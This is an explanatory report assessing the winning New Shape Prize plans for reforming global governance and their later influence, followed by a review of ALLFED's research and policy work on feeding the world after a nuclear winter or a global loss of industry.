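The competition drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries, according to *International Development PhD graduate seeks to remodel global cooperation* (Patel, 2018). International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* describes how regional panels read all the entries and a global panel cut them to about a hundred, then to 14 finalists. The finalists included a science fiction author's proposal for a league of sustainable cities and a scheme based on insurance. The shortlisted entries in the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* include a proposal for a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks, a forerunner of later proposals for a UN body on AGI.

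The deadline slipped from May to September 2017, and the foundation announced the winners in Stockholm on May 29, 2018, six months late. It had promised to pay out the entire $5 million but gave three winners $600,000 each, or $1.8 million in total. Democracy Without Borders noted the difference at the time, but some later accounts get it wrong. Countercurrents' *A World Federation* (2018) reprints the three winning entries and says in its introduction to them that five authors shared the full $5 million.

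### A UN with laws and an army

The economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, the retired UN environment official Arthur Dahl and the international lawyer Maja Groff wanted to rewrite the UN Charter. Each of the UN's 193 members now has one vote in the General Assembly, which mostly makes recommendations. Under their plan, the Assembly could pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment. It would have 758 representatives, with one to 40 per country depending on population. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years, voters would choose half for the next eight, and voters would choose all of them after that.

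A 24-member Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would lose their vetoes. Important decisions would need 16 votes, including five of the eight most populous countries on the council and nine of the other 16. No country could block a decision alone, but four of the eight most populous could do so together. The proposal also included a second chamber of civil-society advocates, who would represent causes such as human rights rather than countries and would at first only give advice.

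To enforce all this, the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, would gain authority over every member. Only 71 countries accepted that authority at the time. If a government ignored a judgment and sanctions failed, the UN could send its own standing force of 500,000 to a million volunteers. The proposal estimated that 800,000 troops would cost about $70 billion a year, compared with the $8–9 billion then spent on UN peacekeeping. It suggested funding the new UN with a share of national sales taxes. A contribution of 0.1% of world output would have raised $75.5 billion, nearly all of which would have gone to the force. After two years of preparation, every country would disarm over ten years, keeping only what it needed for a narrow form of self-defense.

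This is the only winning plan that could force a government to obey a decision it rejects, which makes it the most direct answer to the problem the foundation set. But a UN army in a largely disarmed world might be a step toward a totalitarian world state, which the foundation's own 2015 report had listed among the forms that bad global governance might take. To guard against this, the plan would allow no country to supply more than 3% of the troops, put no bases in the eight most populous countries, and limit what the UN could do through a bill of rights. However, a chamber of the UN's own court would interpret that bill of rights, so citizens would have to bring complaints against the UN to one of its own bodies.

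### A UN that gives its work away

Natalie Samarasinghe, then head of the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), called Security Council reform a "red herring". Her plan would change the UN's agencies, whose members can alter those agencies' rules without a Charter amendment, and would leave the Council and the Charter as they are.

She took her model from the International Labour Organization, where governments, employers and workers have made decisions together since 1919. In her version, states would keep half the seats in each agency, and businesses, non-profit groups and youth organizations would share the rest equally. An agency with 193 member states would gain 64 members from each of these three groups. The World Food Programme's board would double from 36 to 72. States would elect the new members to five-year terms by a two-thirds vote, after experts had publicly flagged any misconduct.

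The enlarged agencies would hand most of their development work to companies, charities and local bodies that bid for it. Samarasinghe estimated that development took about 75% of the UN's funding and two-thirds of its staff, although others could often do the work better. The UN could then concentrate on mediation, human rights and emergencies.

One worry is that companies would help decide which jobs the UN gives up and then bid for them. Samarasinghe even presents the contracts as a reason for businesses to join. Her safeguards are public assessments, expert investigators and procurement advice from members who are not bidding. These might be enough in an agency with strong staff, but are less likely to be enough in a weak one.

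Samarasinghe's funding calculations for her plan are wrong. She wrote that ten companies with revenues of $5 billion each would raise $500 million if they paid 0.01% of it, but they would raise $5 million. She made the same mistake with a fee on large companies in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business. She got $64.5 billion, more than the whole UN system costs in a year, but her inputs give about $650 million. She said the larger figure was only an illustration, and the plan could survive without it. Still, she promised states a reform that would need no extra money from them, and it is surprising that the error got through the judging.

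Samarasinghe's plan also does little about the gravest risks. Better agencies would help in a famine or an epidemic, but they would leave a nuclear-armed government as free to act as before. She answered that good prevention would make the Security Council matter less over time. That is plausible for civil wars but much less so for a standoff between the United States and Russia.

### Policy by online deliberation

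Soushiant Zanganehpour, founder of the software company Swae, wanted to bypass governments. He thought ordinary people might put humanity ahead of their own countries, but national leaders never would because it would end their careers.

His process starts with a digital identity recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, so that each person counts once. People then propose policies anonymously, and AI helps them find facts and improve the writing. Another AI tool searches the debate for points on which opposing groups agree. A "Ministry of Ideas" collects the most popular proposals and passes them to a "Parliament for Citizens", where people vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, and can take it back at any time. Cities, countries and the world would each have versions of both institutions. There would also be a parliament of mayors and an online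 court for people who agree to use it. The results would be tested in special economic and political zones.

None of this needs a treaty at first, since anyone can build a website and send its conclusions to governments, though the zones would need a government's permission. The long-term aim is for the new institutions to replace existing ones, and states would have to give up more power for that than any UN treaty has required.

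Zanganehpour claimed that his system would be a thousand times faster and cheaper than present ones, but gave no evidence for either number. His better evidence comes from citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands, whose members came to trust one another and to accept results they had opposed. But those assemblies were small groups of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who met in person for months, whereas an open website attracts the people who care most. The governments and voters with the final say also rejected the assemblies' recommended reforms, and his plan would face the same problem on a larger scale. Today's language models can do much of the drafting and summarizing he imagined in 2017, but his proposal still lacks any way to make a government act on the result.

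### Getting past the veto

Amending the UN Charter requires the agreement of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Samarasinghe said the five "are in no rush" to change it. Under the Lopez-Claros plan, Britain and France would each lose the veto and get five votes out of 758, with no guaranteed seat on the new council. Russia would have ten votes and a council seat about half the time. It is hard to see what would persuade them to accept this. Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* calls the effect of the veto "structural paralysis" and gives Syria as an example. The case for removing the veto is therefore strong, but the governments that use it most have the least reason to agree.

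Smaller countries might object too. By the plan's numbers, 56 countries would have a larger share of the Assembly's votes than they do now, and 137 would have a smaller one. An amendment needs the support of 129 countries, so even if all 56 gainers supported it, 73 of the others would have to vote to shrink their own share. They might, because a smaller share could be worth more if the Assembly gained the power to make law, but dozens of governments would have to accept that argument.

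Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff replied that crises change what is possible. They pointed out that nobody in 1938 would have believed in the European Union, yet its first forerunner existed by 1951. But a world war came in between, and the purpose of the prize was to avoid that kind of disaster. They also argued that willing countries could go ahead without the others under a new charter, as they did with the International Criminal Court. The court does work without the United States, Russia and China, but a security system without them could not disarm them, and they hold most of the world's nuclear weapons.

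Legitimacy is a difficulty for all three plans. A popular vote for the General Assembly would mean little in a country without free elections, and China alone would have 40 seats. In Samarasinghe's agencies, states would choose the newcomers and could pick friendly ones. She hoped that long slates of candidates and public vetting would discourage this. UNA-UK has since argued that bringing in more parties slows decisions but makes people more likely to carry them out. The labor organization's long history gives that argument some support.

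### Was a prize the right tool?

Kyle Evanoff of the Council on Foreign Relations was doubtful about the New Shape Prize. His *Rise of the Prize* compares it with the successful Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people 100 kilometers up twice in two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million trying, and anyone could see whether a craft had succeeded. Essays on world government have no such test, so the judges must rely on their own opinions.

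In March 2017, before the entries were in, Maria Ivanova, the jury's chair, told NPR as an ambassador for the competition that she wanted companies, NGOs and private citizens to have a role in governance alongside states. All three winning entries included such a role. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice chairman, said in the same NPR story that the foundation was "agnostic" about the kind of solution. The jury had about eight members and may well have reached the same result without Ivanova, but her stated preference is the kind of subjectivity that Evanoff had in mind.

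He also argued that ideas are worth little unless someone puts them into practice. In its original call, the foundation had promised to support the winning ideas "ultimately towards implementation". Eight years after the awards, no UN agency has adopted Samarasinghe's four-way structure, and the Security Council's permanent members still have their vetoes.

### From working groups to a campaign

After the ceremony, in June 2018, the foundation set up five working groups to develop ideas from the competition and present them that November, according to Paris Peace Forum's *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018). Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation* says proposals at this stage should be "operational, legitimate and viable". Common Home of Humanity, a losing finalist that had proposed a legal framework to protect the Earth system, ran one of the groups.

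Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff presented their plan in Paris, at the British parliament and to a meeting of chief justices in New Delhi, and defended parts of it before outside reviewers in February 2019. *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, a page published by the International Environment Forum, records this work. Dahl is the forum's president. Cambridge University Press published the group's book, with the same title as their entry, in 2020, and the group grew into an organization called the Global Governance Forum. They say the foundation's support made a critical difference to the book. This is the best-documented result of the prize, although it affected the literature on UN reform and not the UN itself.

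Samarasinghe took a more political route and co-founded the campaign Together First. Participants at the Stockholm event started it, and UNA-UK launched it with partners at the Paris Peace Forum. For its opening stunt, the campaign invited the public to cast a "people's veto" against bad governance. With the foundation's backing and a secretariat at UNA-UK, it grew to include more than 150 NGOs. In 2020 the UN held a worldwide public consultation for its 75th anniversary and accepted Together First as a partner.

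### How much reached the Pact for the Future?

The anniversary led to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by Secretary-General António Guterres, and then to the Summit of the Future in New York, where the UN's members adopted the Pact for the Future on September 22, 2024. The non-binding Pact calls for a more representative Security Council, talks on limiting the veto, and a larger role for young people. It does not create an elected world assembly or a UN army, and it leaves states in control of the agencies.

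UNA-UK says that Together First's priorities "were reflected in" the consultation and in *Our Common Agenda*. That is a campaign's account of its own success, and "reflected" could mean only that the two sets of priorities were similar. There is firmer evidence that a prizewinner worked inside the process that led toward the Pact. In *Remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall*, Samarasinghe (2021) says she was on the team that ran the UN's consultation. However, she was already running a national UN association before she won the prize, and might have joined the team anyway.

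Stronger evidence would trace a passage of the Pact to a New Shape entry, but nobody has done this. Espinosa and Türk (2021) make a comparable link for another proposal. They report that Guterres endorsed a proposal for a world social summit from Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of government. Türk is the forum's president, so he had reason to notice, but readers can check the claim against Guterres's report.

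The general ideas were also widely shared. A commission of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published a report on the crisis of global governance in 2015, a year before the prize opened (Stimson Center, 2025). In 2021 the center's *Making the UN More Relevant Is Within Our Reach* called for a world summit on governance in 2023. The 2024 summit resembles that request more closely than it resembles any of the winning entries. Stimson had helped to launch Together First, and Stimson Center (2021) thanks both Samarasinghe and the foundation's Jens Orback in its acknowledgments. These people were reading and advising one another, which makes it nearly impossible to say whose idea came first. Other campaigners ran a months-long collection of civil society proposals for the same summit, published as the *Interim People's Pact for the Future* (2023).

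In March 2023 the foundation published five more suggestions from Samarasinghe, who was by then at the Open Society Foundations. The suggestions in *Five ways UN can help solve the global trust crisis* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2023) include making wider participation the norm and senior appointments transparent, both of which she had asked for in her prize entry.

### Other philanthropic approaches

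The MacArthur Foundation's 100&Change competition, which NPR compared with the New Shape Prize, offered a single grant of $100 million to carry out the winning project. That deals with Evanoff's complaint about implementation, but it suits projects that a charity can run by itself, and a charity can't reform the General Assembly by itself. The Stimson Center formed a commission led by two former officials, Madeleine Albright and Ibrahim Gambari, and kept publishing for a decade. The Rockefeller Foundation has polled people around the world about international cooperation and is bringing them together to test new ideas.

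The closest successor to the Lopez-Claros plan is the Article 109 Coalition, named after the part of the UN Charter that allows for a conference to review it. The UN's founders expected such a conference within ten years, but it has never happened. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff wanted to start with one, but so did many reformers before them, so the resemblance does not show that the prize led to the campaign. The coalition launched in September 2025, during the General Assembly's busiest week, with former heads of state taking part, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA*. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, is paying for some of the work. The campaign's one advantage over earlier attempts at reform is that the five permanent members cannot veto the decision to call a conference, though all five would have to ratify any change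 to the Charter.

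## How does ALLFED propose to feed people after a global catastrophe?

ALLFED prepares for the possibility that efforts to prevent a global catastrophe fail. Its research goes back to *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce on how to produce food after a disaster that ruins harvests. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED in 2017 because nobody else was working on food for a disaster of that size, according to Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, which JuanGarcia and colleagues cite.

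ALLFED plans for two kinds of disaster. One is the abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, such as a nuclear winter. The other is a worldwide loss of electricity or industry, which García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2024) call "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*. A solar storm, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse or an extreme pandemic could cause it. Farmers would lose fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, and yields would fall by an estimated 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn. A large nuclear war could cause both disasters at once.

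On its website, ALLFED estimates about a 10% chance of losing all food production this century, and gives the same figure for a global loss of electricity and industry. The first estimate is hard to reconcile with the group's own research, in which even the worst nuclear winter leaves more than a tenth of the harvest.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

Most of ALLFED's food modeling uses a single severe case, in which 150 teragrams (150 million tonnes) of soot enter the upper atmosphere. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues describe the war that would cause this in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*. The United States and Russia start fighting in May, and 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode over cities, with no overlap between the areas they hit. The explosions start fires that grow into firestorms, which carry soot upward. The black soot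 absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot then spreads around the world and stays aloft for more than a decade, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026).

By the end of the second year, the world's cropland would be 16°C colder on average, with 68% less rain and snow and 85% less sunlight. In most countries outside the tropics, the ground would freeze and farmers could grow very little. Closer to the equator, many crops would survive but grow poorly. The May timing would make the shortage worse, because the northern harvest has not come in by then and food stores are near their lowest.

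Estimates of the crop damage are fairly close. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues, which ALLFED uses as its starting point, found that crop production would fall by 89% and that 75% of the world's people would starve. An ALLFED study of crop relocation found a fall of 85%, and *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, which used a different crop model and covered only maize, found 80%. These results are good evidence that crops would fail in such a climate, but they are not evidence that a war would produce one, and much of the research in this field depends on the same few climate simulations.

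### How much soot would there be?

The amount of soot depends on six quantities: how many warheads strike cities, how much burnable material the cities contain, how much of it burns, how much smoke each tonne makes, how much of the smoke escapes being removed by rain, and how much of what remains reaches the stratosphere. Errors in these quantities multiply, so overestimating each by a third would give more than five times the true amount of soot.

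Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist, helped write the climate study behind the 150-teragram case and remains the best-known proponent of the severe projections. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) hosted a lecture by him in October 2026. According to the abstract in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, or close to the whole population.

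The main challenge has come from American weapons laboratories. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos argued in 2018 that far less soot would reach the stratosphere than Toon and his co-authors assumed. Outside researchers have had trouble checking this because the laboratory's code and data are hard to get. Critics have also accused Toon's side of choosing pessimistic inputs throughout.

Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The resulting study, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosion and the damage, and sided with neither camp. It recommended that government agencies support systematic model comparisons. At the launch, its committee said researchers should focus less on extreme cases and more on the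 "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That is a fair criticism of a research program built largely around a 150-teragram scenario, which Rivers and colleagues themselves call a worst case.

Better data could narrow the range. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the burnable material in buildings across the contiguous United States from 1975 to 2020. It helps estimate one of the six numbers for one country, but it cannot show how much of the material would burn.

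The dispute also affects how much of ALLFED's program the world would need. Besides the 150-teragram case, the crop-relocation study modeled wars that produce 16 and 47 teragrams of soot, and found that crop calories would fall by 23% and 53%. According to García Martínez and colleagues, people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while 36% go to farm animals and 9% to biofuels and other uses. After the smallest of the three wars, the remaining 77% of the harvest could in principle feed everyone if countries shared it and stopped using crops for animal feed and biofuels. After the middle one, the same measures would fall somewhat short. Only the largest would require producing huge amounts of food in new ways.

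### Stored food, animal feed and fuel crops

The fastest responses use food that already exists. Rivers and colleagues calculate that in May the world's food stores hold enough to give everyone 2,100 kilocalories a day, the minimum recommended in emergencies, for about 12 months, before accounting for waste. García Martínez and colleagues use an older estimate of around six months. The difference matters because slower responses have to start producing food before the stores run out. The larger figure also includes reserves that countries normally keep in case the next harvest is bad.

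Besides dividing food equally, rationing would require governments to save grain from the first year, when there is still plenty, for the coldest years. They would also have to dry, salt or can the meat from animals that farmers could no longer feed. Some food would come from cutting waste. If prices tripled, waste after harvest would drop from 24–29% of production to 6–10%.

Feeding crops to people instead of animals saves much more. A chicken needs about eight calories of feed for every calorie of food it provides, and cattle need over 30. The corn that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 could have met the calorie needs of 600 million people. Rising prices would push farmers and fuel companies to switch, but Rivers and colleagues assume this would take six months for biofuels and a year for feed. Laws could speed it up. Many countries now require a fixed volume of biofuel regardless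 of the harvest, and ALLFED wants those rules to loosen automatically in a crisis. This is probably its easiest proposal to adopt, since it costs little and would also help after an ordinary bad harvest.

Cows, sheep and goats could still eat grass and straw, which people can't digest. Grass-fed milk might supply about 8.5% of the world's calorie needs. But most modern dairy cows are Holsteins, which farmers have bred for high yields on grain-rich diets, and nobody knows how well they would do if they ate wheat straw for years.

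### Moving crops toward the equator

The next step is to plant different crops in different places. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, by ALLFED's Simon Blouin and colleagues, simulated six major crops with the Mink crop model. In the mildest of its three scenarios, farmers did best by planting more rice and maize, which give high yields in warm places. In the most severe, they had to switch large areas to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed. Relocation roughly doubled food production in the worst years of that scenario, but only from 15% of the normal harvest to about 30%. The study therefore concludes that relocation could save billions of lives but would not prevent widespread famine.

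Rivers and colleagues had earlier assumed a smaller gain. For each country, their model raises the surviving fraction of a normal harvest to the power of 0.8. A surviving 11% becomes 17%, which is 1.54 times as much, and a country with no harvest still has none. The formula is based on a new mix of crops, in which potatoes go from 1.7% of the world's food cropland to 14% and rapeseed from 2.5% to 7%. The change takes ten months to affect harvests.

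Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) were the first to test the main crops under such conditions. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, they grew wheat, canola (a kind of rapeseed) and potatoes in growth chambers. In a dim chamber at 18–20°C, which imitated the tropics in an extreme nuclear winter, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, or about 60% of the global average. Canola and potatoes also did well, though there was only one pot of each. In a chamber that imitated a temperate country, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, while canola stayed upright in the same light. The researchers could still pick some of the wheat grain by hand, but a harvesting machine would get much less.

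These results support ALLFED's general strategy of growing food in the tropics and planting more rapeseed. They also suggest crop models are too optimistic about wheat in temperate countries. The samples were tiny, with three pots of wheat per watering level in the tropical chamber, so they are better for spotting problems like the collapsing stems than for measuring yields.

Potatoes are a weak point in the plan. A New Zealand study, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, left them out because frost damages their leaves. García Martínez and colleagues reply that much of the tropics would stay frost-free during the growing season. Even if they are right, relying on potatoes grown there would make colder countries even more dependent on tropical imports.

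Ultraviolet light could also damage crops, and the estimates by Rivers and colleagues leave it out. Hot soot destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light gets through as the soot clears. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* cites simulations of the 150-teragram case in which ozone losses peak at about 75% worldwide and 65% in the tropics, where the relocated crops would be. The maize study included ultraviolet damage and found a loss no larger than the other studies did, so the effect may not change the worst year much, though it could still slow the recovery.

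### Seaweed and greenhouses

Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and growing it takes little more than ropes, buoys, anchors and boats. In a 2024 study, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues simulated how the red seaweed *Gracilaria tikvahiae* would grow in the oceans of the 150-teragram winter. They found that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs in less than a year. People could not eat nearly that much, because seaweed contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it badly. Rivers and colleagues therefore limit it to 10% of anyone's calories, though animals could eat some of the rest.

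A later ALLFED study by Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025) found that farms could supply about 250 million tonnes of dry seaweed a year, enough to provide that 10%, for $0.50 a kilogram or less. The cheapest places would include Indonesia, Nigeria, India and Peru. Drying accounts for about half the cost and would be harder in cold, damp weather.

Rope is a bigger obstacle. To build seaweed farms at the model's rate of 2,100 square kilometers a day, factories would need to make about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day. Rivers and colleagues put production in 2016 at 223.5 tonnes a day, around 300 times less. They point out that the world already makes enough plastic for the rope, so the shortage would be of machines to twist it into rope.

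Greenhouses would help crops that need more warmth. ALLFED proposes simple wood or plastic frames covered with plastic sheets, which would reduce the cooling that crops face in the tropics from 12.5°C to about 9°C and raise yields by around 44%. The model includes 190 million hectares of these greenhouses, while the world had about 1.3 million hectares of food greenhouses in 2019. They cost more per calorie than most of the other options, so farmers might build fewer than the model assumes.

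### Sugar from wood and protein from gas

Factories can make some foods without sunlight. Wood, straw and other plant fiber contain cellulose, a long chain of sugar molecules that enzymes or acids can break apart. Paper mills already have much of the equipment for handling wood. Rivers and colleagues assume that engineers convert two-thirds of the world's mills, starting two months after the war. The sugar would provide cheap calories but no protein or vitamins.

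Bacteria can supply the protein. Some species live on methane, the main component of natural gas, and companies already grow them in tanks to make animal feed. The factories are expensive and slow to build, so the protein would arrive later than the sugar. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examined whether the United States could feed itself with no farming at all, a harsher test than ALLFED's. It found that bacteria grown on natural gas were one of the most scalable options and that feeding the country seemed feasible with some advance warning. Current versions of this food do not provide complete nutrition, and filling the gaps would be "possible but challenging".

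ALLFED has also studied food made from carbon dioxide, including synthetic fats. JuanGarcia and colleagues summarize a comparison of twelve ways to make such food. Synthetic fats and bacteria that feed on hydrogen stood out. Both turn more than 10% of the energy they use into food energy, and their costs are close to those of butter, egg powder and whey powder. Synthetic carbohydrates have not yet proved viable. Energy is the main constraint on all twelve methods. A person's daily 2,100 kilocalories equal about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, so a process that is 10% efficient needs about 24 kilowatt-hours to feed one person for a day, not far below what an average American home uses in a day. That may be acceptable for supplying fat or protein, but it would be a very expensive way to provide most of the world's calories. Rivers and colleagues left these foods out of their model.

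### A calorie budget for the worst case

The model by Rivers and colleagues combines most of these responses. It calculates the food available in each month for ten years after the war and spreads it out to maximize the food in the leanest month. The result is the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in that month if everyone else got nothing. The table gives the results with and without international food trade. Each row adds a response to the ones above it.

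| Response | Needs met without food trade | Needs met with food trade | Kilocalories per person per day with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | not given | not given |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops diverted after a delay | 29% | 52% | 1,090 |
| Stored food and meat rationed for the coldest years | 37% | not given | not given |
| People always fed before animals and biofuels | 51% | 69% | 1,450 |
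| All the resilient foods in the model | 68% | 109% | 2,290 |

With trade, careful use of ordinary food provides about 1,450 kilocalories per person a day, 650 less than people need. Relocated crops add about 350, which reduces the gap to 300. Seaweed can add up to 210, the model's limit for seaweed in the diet, which leaves a gap of 90. Greenhouses, sugar from fiber and bacterial protein would then have to supply about 280 to reach the model's total of 2,290, slightly more than people need. This breakdown is approximate because the relocated crops figure is an average over the first 53 months and the seaweed figure is a maximum.

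Trade matters about as much as all the resilient foods together. The world could feed 69% of its people with trade but no resilient foods, and 68% with every resilient food but no trade. Without trade, some countries would starve while others had a surplus. Even the normal harvest of 2020 would meet only 94% of needs in the model if food trade stopped.

The order in which foods become available also matters. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) estimates when some of them could be available in large amounts. These estimates complement the starting dates in the model.

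| Months after the war | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waste falls, and farmers stop breeding most livestock | Rivers and colleagues |
| 1 | Construction of seaweed farms begins | Rivers and colleagues |
| 2 | Work begins on greenhouses, sugar factories and protein plants | Rivers and colleagues |
| About 6 | Seaweed and sugar from fiber could become significant | Pham and colleagues |
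| 10 | Relocated crops begin to improve harvests | Rivers and colleagues |
| About 12 | Bacterial protein could become significant | Pham and colleagues |
| 33 | Construction of new protein plants stops, as they would no longer repay their cost | Rivers and colleagues |

For the first half-year, people would live almost entirely on stored food, meat and whatever was still growing. Without trade, many people in Nigeria would starve before the new foods arrived, because the country has little stored food and a late growing season.

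Enough calories would not guarantee a healthy diet. Pham and colleagues designed menus for three successive periods and found no shortages that would necessarily be fatal, but vitamins D, E and K were repeatedly low. In the first period, if the grain stores were unavailable, people would eat so much meat that their protein intake might be dangerous. The standard of 2,100 kilocalories is an average for a population and would be too little for most adult men.

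### When industry fails

ALLFED's work on the loss of industry is newer and less unified. Much of it is about keeping electricity, water and workers available so that food can still reach people.

Wood gas is one way to replace fuel and electricity. When wood gets very hot with too little air to burn completely, it gives off a mixture of gases that an ordinary car engine can use. A 2025 study by Williams, Croft and colleagues examined whether people could modify cars to run on this gas and generate electricity for critical services. Cars are a sensible choice because so many already exist, but they would power a clinic or a water pump much more easily than a steel mill.

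Water pipes could fail even if the power stayed on. JuanGarcia and colleagues report that frost in a severe nuclear winter would reach deep enough to freeze up to nine million kilometers of city pipes, which could cut off water to more than two billion people in 92 countries. A companion study found that piling soil on top of the pipes would remove much of the risk, but millions of kilometers would still be vulnerable, and factories make only a fraction of the heating cable that cities would need.

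ALLFED studies how to keep essential workers on the job during a pandemic. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues compared the likely supply of highly protective masks and suits with the number of essential workers, running many simulations because both numbers are uncertain. They also interviewed experts about existing plans. Another team studied whether workplaces could clean their air with filters made for other uses, such as the large bag filters from coal plants. The team found that some countries could equip their vital industries within a year. A fast pandemic would spread sooner than that, so the team also recommends other methods, such as ultraviolet lamps.

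Denkenberger and others have also studied the combined disaster, in which farmers face a nuclear winter with no industry and plow with animals. By clearing new land, the farmers could eventually grow enough wheat to meet 80% of the world's calorie needs. But the animals would eat part of it and there would be little trade, so the harvest would meet only about 30% of human needs.

Blouin and colleagues estimate in another study that a war between the United States and Russia would directly destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but that the loss of suppliers could reduce industrial output by 25%. The calorie budget does not include any damage to industry, even though it relies on factories making hundreds of times more rope and huge amounts of plastic sheeting, and on a new protein industry. Rivers and colleagues acknowledge this omission and describe their results as a best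 case that shows what would be possible in principle.

### What would have to go right

Continued trade is the assumption that makes the most difference, and Rivers and colleagues do not expect trade to continue without agreements made in advance. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, all far smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. A few bans by major exporters could lead most other countries to follow. ALLFED argues that countries export more readily when they can produce more, so plans for resilient foods would help keep trade going. Australia and Argentina would have surpluses, and countries with long coasts would soon have more seaweed than they could eat. This is plausible for the second or third year, but governments would be deciding whether to ban exports in the first few months,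 before the extra food existed, and would have to trust that it was coming.

These plans also need governments that can ration food, overrule the meat industry and direct factories. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, warns that even a limited nuclear war could bring down food, water and power systems and overwhelm governments when people most needed them. ALLFED points to the Second World War, when British farmers switched to staple crops and rationing improved the diets of the poorest. Britain is an example of what a determined government can do, but it kept a working government and went on importing food, and Rivers and colleagues concede that imported meat may explain some of the improvement. Countries far from the fighting could repeat this more easily than countries under attack.

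The speed of construction is the least convincing part. As evidence that seaweed farming can grow quickly, Rivers and colleagues cite an area in the South China Sea where farms expanded from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. That is 15 square kilometers in 11 years, while their model requires 2,100 square kilometers of new farms every day. Factories have greatly increased their output in wartime, and people would be far more motivated after a nuclear war than these farmers were. Even so, an increase on this scale would be hard to believe without a trial.

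ALLFED largely agrees, and its papers list many trials that nobody has run. García Martínez and colleagues call for tests of how quickly farmers can switch to unfamiliar crops, how fast a country can put up greenhouses and how quickly a seaweed farm can grow. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the research and demonstration plants their resilient-food results assume would cost $30 million to $300 million, a figure from a paper that compared resilient foods with AI safety as a use of money. That is a small amount for a government but many times what ALLFED, which halved its budget in 2025, could raise. The world is not prepared, so until someone pays for those trials, the 109% in the calorie budget is an estimate of what a prepared world could do.

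## Have governments acted on ALLFED's research?

Most of ALLFED's plans would need a government to carry them out. ALLFED therefore began shifting resources from research to policy in 2023, as international tensions rose, and set up a policy team in 2024. In late 2025, ALLFED (2025) told potential donors that it had made "tangible progress on implementation", partly through "institutional plans", but it did not name a government that had adopted one.

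ALLFED has completed one government-commissioned study, but there is no clear case of a government changing a plan because of its research. Much of the evidence of its influence consists of meetings and briefings, which is weak because officials meet many people whose advice they never follow. The commissioned study is stronger evidence, since someone in government wanted the answer enough to ask for it. The strongest evidence would be a changed plan or budget, especially if the government cited the research.

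### How a small group approaches a government

ALLFED starts by looking for countries where a plan would do the most good, using models of how each would fare with much less sunlight. It then identifies the important officials, researchers and companies there and consults them while writing the plan. It also tries to present its unusual subject as part of a problem officials already worry about.

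The phrase "global catastrophic food failure" allows an official who doubts that nuclear winter would happen to accept that the food supply might fail for another reason. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that give nuclear war, a climate-changing eruption and a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation each a more than 10% chance of happening this century. The broader phrase is also more diplomatic, because a country that openly prepared for nuclear winter might appear to its rivals to be preparing for nuclear war. The drawback is that a government can agree about food resilience in general and then prepare only for familiar droughts.

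In 2023 ALLFED put the cost of writing a basic national plan at $10,000, and one with more tailoring and more contact with officials at about $100,000. By then it had published outlines of what such plans should contain for the United States, Australia and Argentina, but no government was obliged to act on them. ALLFED hopes that once one country adopts its proposals, others will accept them more readily, which would make the first adoption worth far more than its direct effect.

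For one project, ALLFED wants to work through industry instead, by persuading makers of fluorescent bulbs to lobby for indoor air standards that would probably require a lot of germicidal ultraviolet light. The companies would sell more bulbs, and there would be a larger stock to protect essential workers in an extreme pandemic. The plan is clever because the manufacturers would have their own reason to keep lobbying after ALLFED's money ran out. In late 2025, ALLFED was still looking for the $80,000 to $120,000 the project would cost.

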